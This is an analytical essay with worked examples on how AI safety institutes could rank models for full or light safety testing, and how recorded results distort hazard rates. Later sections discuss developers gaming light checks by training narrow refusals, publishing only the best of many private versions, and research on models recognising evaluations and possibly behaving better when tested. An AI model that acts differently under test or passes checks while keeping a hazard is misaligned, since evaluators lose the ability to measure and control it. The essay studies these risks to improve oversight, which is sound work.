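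Official testers may also have too few results to train a useful score. Suppose the American centre's 40 evaluations had covered 40 different models, and 30 had passed. The pass rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, before the centre tried to distinguish one kind of model from another. Models and tests change quickly, so results from a year ago may not help much in predicting how the next release will perform. A large developer that tests hundreds of versions of its models during training would be better able to build such a score.

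## Ranking AI models by predicted chance of passing: a worked example

In this hypothetical example, an institute has 40 new models to check before release and enough specialists to test 10 of them fully. The other 30 get a light check. Four of the 40 are hazardous, meaning they have a dangerous ability or fault that should delay their release. On average, a full test detects 80% of the hazardous models it is used on, and a light check detects 20%. Neither raises false alarms.

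The institute uses software trained on past results to estimate each model's chance of passing, and fully tests the 10 models with the lowest scores. Those 10 include three of the four hazardous models, so the score ranks models well but not perfectly.

### How the records exaggerate the difference

| | 10 lowest scores, full test | Other 30, light check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous models | 3 | 1 | |
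| True hazard rate | 30% | 3.3% | 9 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Hazards found on average | 2.4 | 0.2 | |
| Expected recorded rate | 24% | 0.7% | 36 |

The low-scoring models are nine times as likely to be hazardous as the others, but in the records they appear 36 times as likely. The recorded ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the detection rates (9 × 4 = 36).

The records also overstate the score's AUC. Using the two-group calculation from the radiotherapy model, the AUC is 0.78 on the true hazards (the average of 3/4 and 29/36) but 0.86 on the expected records (the average of 2.4/2.6 and 29.8/37.4).

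On average, the institute records 1.4 hazardous models as passes. A score retrained on those records gives models in the larger group a 99.3% chance of passing, although their chance of being safe is 96.7%. The two groups stay in the same order, so the institute keeps fully testing the same kinds of model, and the next set of records contains the same error.

The error matters most when managers use the scores to decide how many testers to hire. Fully testing all 30 of the other models would find an average of 0.6 more hazards than light checks. A manager who mistook the recorded rate for the true rate would expect only 0.12 more, a fifth of the real benefit.

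Dividing each recorded rate by its detection rate would recover the true figures, but the institute would have to know both detection rates. It would also need more data, because the light checks find nothing in 80% of rounds, and dividing zero by the 20% detection rate gives a corrected rate of zero.

### When likely passers go first

An institute that wanted to approve models quickly might give the full tests to the 10 with the highest scores. Suppose the fourth hazardous model is equally likely to be anywhere among the 30 highest, so it has a one-in-three chance of a full test. The institute then finds one of the four hazards on average, compared with 2.6 when it starts with the lowest scores, because the three hazardous models that were correctly given low scores get only light checks.

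The records would also make the score look useless. The recorded hazard rate would be 2.7% for the 10 highest-scoring models and 2.4% for the rest, although the true rates are 3.3% and 12.2%. Managers might therefore drop the score when they could have used it to decide which models to review.

Suppose instead that every model has to wait for a full test. With 10 tests a quarter, the 10 lowest-scoring models wait nine months for theirs to begin, and seven of those 10 are harmless. The institute eventually finds 3.2 of the four hazards, more than it can find with only 10 full tests.

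But testing is voluntary in the United States and Britain, so a developer can leave the queue. If the developers of the last 10 models release them after a light check, the institute will have done 30 full tests and found 1.4 hazards. It would have found 2.6 by fully testing the 10 lowest-scoring models instead.

### Random checks in a small pool

Random checks exposed fraud that the customs model had missed, so the institute might try them too. Suppose it gives eight full tests to the lowest-scoring models and two to models drawn at random from the other 32. If the first eight still include the same three hazardous models, the fourth has a 2 in 32 chance of a full test. A full test finds a hazard 80% of the time, so the chance of finding the fourth model's hazard this way is only 5%. With light checks included, the chance of finding it rises from 20% to about 24%.

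The two random tests could easily lose more detections than they add. If one of the three hazardous models had been ranked ninth or tenth, its chance of detection would fall from 80% to 24%. The change finds fewer hazards on average if the probability of a hazardous model being in one of those places is more than about 7%. That probability would be 53% if the three were scattered at random among the 10 lowest places.

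The same plan works much better for an inspectorate with 100 times as many cases:

| | 40 models | 4,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random full tests | 2 | 200 |
| Hazards they find on average | 0.05 | 5 |
| Chance that they find none | 95% | Under 1% |

The larger inspectorate would learn from five finds that its score was missing something. The institute would have to wait 20 rounds on average for one find, and by then the models would have changed completely. Meanwhile, two clean results in almost every round might reassure managers more than they should.

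A statistical correction can't make up for the small number of tests. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) describes how to correct a cheap score with random audits, weighted like those in the tax lottery. Here each hazard found by a random test would count as 16. When the light checks find nothing, in 95% of rounds the institute would estimate that there were no hazards among the 32 models, and in the other 5% it would estimate 16. These estimates average 0.8, the same as full tests of all 32 would find, but the institute would learn almost nothing from a single round.

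### What could replace random checks

The institute could fully test older models when it has no launches to prepare for. Testing 10 of the 30 lightly checked models after release would give it a 27% chance of finding the missed hazard, and testing all 30 would give it an 80% chance. These tests would come too late to stop the release, but a developer can still restrict a model that it runs on its own computers. The results would also correct the records before the next retraining.

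The institute could also run the light check on models that full tests have already shown to be hazardous, which would measure how much the light check misses without any more full tests. After five rounds it would have about 12 such models, and the light check would flag two or three of them. This estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that the light check is much weaker than the full test. The estimate might still be too optimistic for high-scoring models if their hazards are harder to spot.

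Improving the light check may be the best use of the time. Raising its detection rate from 20% to 24% would increase the chance of finding the fourth hazard as much as the two random full tests do, without taking a full test away from any low-scoring model.

Pooling records gives each institute more cases to learn from. If ten institutes each had 40 models, with no overlap, and each made two random checks per round, together they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one missed hazard per round. They would probably test many of the same models, which would reduce the benefit.

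Existing shared records also have large gaps. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used Every Eval Ever, a public collection of results from 165 models on 36 benchmarks. Only 15% of the possible model-benchmark combinations had results, and 59% of pairs of models had no benchmark in common.

The method partly gets around this by comparing models' answers to similar questions, not just identical ones. On a fuller subset of 45 models and 16 tasks, combining it with an older method cut the average error in predicting missing scores from 9.6 to 6.9 percentage points. However, the method needs the models' actual answers, and institutes may be reluctant to share answers about weapons or hacking.

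### How developers may respond

Developers can change their models to get better scores. Researchers study this kind of behaviour under the name "strategic classification". *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) uses the example of a software company that filters job applicants with a model. An applicant with features *x* chooses the change *a* that gives the largest value of

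benefit from the decision f(x + a) − cost of the change c(a, x)

Such a change can be a real improvement, like a loan applicant paying off debts, or gaming, like hiding them. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) assumes that improvement takes more effort than gaming. An AI developer could improve a model by removing a dangerous ability, or game the light check by training the model to refuse only the kinds of questions in that check.

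*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) adds that gaming may be cheaper than improving the model but less certain to work. Suppose avoiding a full test is worth $4 million to a developer because it can launch sooner. Gaming costs $1 million and works 60% of the time, while removing the dangerous ability costs $5 million and always works.

| Developer's choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
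| Do nothing | $0 |
| Game the light check | 0.6 × $4 million − $1 million = $1.4 million |
| Remove the ability | $4 million − $5 million = −$1 million |

The developer games the check. If the institute keeps changing its questions and gaming works only 20% of the time, gaming loses the developer $0.2 million on average, so it accepts the full test. It removes the ability only if doing so becomes cheap enough. In the paper's model, moving the cut-off changes who finds it worthwhile to respond, but whether they game or improve depends on how much each costs and how well it works.

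Successful gaming also affects other models, because the number of full tests is fixed. If the hazardous model in tenth place moves to eleventh, the institute fully tests a harmless model instead and finds an average of 2.0 hazards rather than 2.6.

Secrecy makes gaming harder, but *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that complete secrecy isn't always best. Releasing some information about a rule can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. An institute might therefore announce which abilities it tests but keep the questions secret. The result comes from a mathematical model that assumes people respond as well as they can, given what they know. *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (2020) cautions that real people are unlikely to do this. A large AI company, which has specialist staff and can test its own models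 repeatedly, may come closer than a job applicant.

### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, provides real evidence of what developers do when a score matters to them. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

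Choosing the best of several results raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. The researchers showed this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them.

Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, publishing the better of two identical copies would raise the published score by about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would raise it by about 21. Real versions also differ in quality, so a developer that picks the highest-scoring version is partly picking a better model. For example, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

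The paper's simulations leave the size of the effect unclear. In one passage, testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. Testing more versions can only increase the expected best score, so the two figures can't describe the same simulation.

The site also gave some models far more comparisons than others. Google and OpenAI each had a model that appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest share for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Extra comparisons make a score more precise, but they also give the provider more of the visitors' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, though the benefit for other tasks was limited.

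Attention can therefore raise a model's score without making the model better in general. This would become a self-fulfilling loop if the site showed models more often because they ranked highly. The paper shows that attention was uneven, but not that ranking caused it.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that they had submitted models themselves. They recommend that the site publish every score, limit the number of private versions and show models more often when their scores are uncertain.

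Private retesting would be a more serious problem in a safety test. In the 40-model example, a hazardous model has a 20% chance of passing a full test. If its developer could submit five versions with the same hazard, and the test's mistakes were independent, at least one version would pass 67% of the time. An institute could guard against this by keeping every result and treating one version's failure as evidence against the others.

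### Models that can recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in a test without its developer intending it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal signals to tell test prompts from prompts in ordinary use, with an AUC above 0.7. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of whether it behaved as intended and often identified their exact purpose.

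The classifier result shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but it doesn't show that they act on it. Tests may also be worded differently from ordinary requests, so the classifier might be detecting a difference in style.

If models do behave better when they recognise a test, the effect on the ranking depends on which tests they recognise. Suppose recognition cuts the detection rate of light checks from 20% to 5% but doesn't affect full tests. The low-scoring models would then appear 144 times as likely to be hazardous as the others, when they are nine times as likely. If recognition halved both detection rates, the apparent ratio would stay at 36, but the institute would find 1.3 hazards instead of 2.6.

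### Predicting expensive results from cheap ones

A ranking is only as good as its predictions, and results on general benchmarks are surprisingly predictable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the combinations filled in. They predict a missing score, after rescaling, as

overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

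The two *u* values describe the model and the two *v* values describe the benchmark. When the researchers hid known scores, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual scores. For pairs of models at least five points apart on a benchmark, the method ranked the better one first 92% of the time.

They also tested it on 27 newly released models, using only data from models released earlier. The typical model's median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error because they count the known scores as predictions with no error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the median of all 25 errors is the third-smallest error among the 15 scores that were actually predicted.

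*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts results on expensive tests of AI agents from short questions that cost less than 1% as much. Its average error was below 4 percentage points, and it correctly picked the better of two models about 85% of the time. The study had only 14 models, which make 91 pairs, so at that rate the method would put about 14 pairs in the wrong order.

A new agent's coding ability can be estimated before it attempts any tasks. In *Agent psychometrics* (2026), such an estimate was as accurate as one based on about ten randomly chosen tasks. Predicting results on a new benchmark was much harder.

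New kinds of model are also harder to predict. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 ways of estimating a model's full score from at most 50 questions. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, fitting a simple regression to randomly chosen questions gave an average error 37% lower than averaging the answers did. When the new models were stronger than the earlier ones, none of the existing methods consistently beat the plain average. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting the top 30% of models from weaker ones.

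The exception in both papers was a method that starts with the random sample and uses predictions only to adjust it:

estimate = average on tested questions + (1 − n/N) × (predicted average on untested questions − predicted average on tested questions)

Suppose a model gets 60% on 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, and it was predicted to get 55% on those questions and 50% on the others. The tested questions were probably easier than the rest, so the estimate for the whole benchmark falls to 60 − 0.95 × 5 = 55.25%, where 0.95 is the share of questions not tested and 5 is the gap between the two predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that this method's advantage was modest and shrank for unfamiliar models.

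Models can be unusual without being stronger. *ProEval* (2026) reports that past results are a poor starting point for models whose behaviour differs from the rest, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that their method is unreliable for a model with no close match. An institute could therefore give a full test to any model that is unlike any in its records, whatever its score.

Most of this research predicts abilities such as mathematics and coding rather than hazards. Easily measured signals, such as model size, may predict safety less well. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), the correlation between the size of 26 small models and their average safety scores was only 0.10. With so few models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, and the result may not hold for the largest models.

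### The case for ranking

An institute that can't test every model fully also misses hazards when it chooses models without a score. If it drew 10 of the 40 models at random for full testing, each hazardous model would have a 25% chance of a full test and a 35% chance of detection overall.

| Who gets the 10 full tests | Hazards found on average, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| The 10 lowest scores | 2.6 |
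| The 8 lowest scores, if they include the same three hazards, and 2 at random | 2.64 |
| 10 at random | 1.4 |
| The 10 highest scores | 1.0 |

The institute would have to fully test 30 randomly chosen models to find as many hazards as it finds by testing the 10 with the lowest scores. The score doesn't have to be very good to help. Ten models chosen at random would include one of the four hazardous models on average, so any score that usually places two of them in the bottom 10 does better.

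An arbitrary order may also be worse than a random one. If the institute tests models in the order that companies offer them, a developer with something to hide can offer its model late.

The strongest argument for a random draw is that it gives the fourth hazardous model a 35% chance of detection, compared with 20% under the ranking. But the ranking gives each of the other three an 80% chance, so the fourth hazard would have to be more than nine times as serious as each of the others for the random draw to prevent more harm on average. This could happen if the most dangerous model is also the least like any that the institute has tested before.
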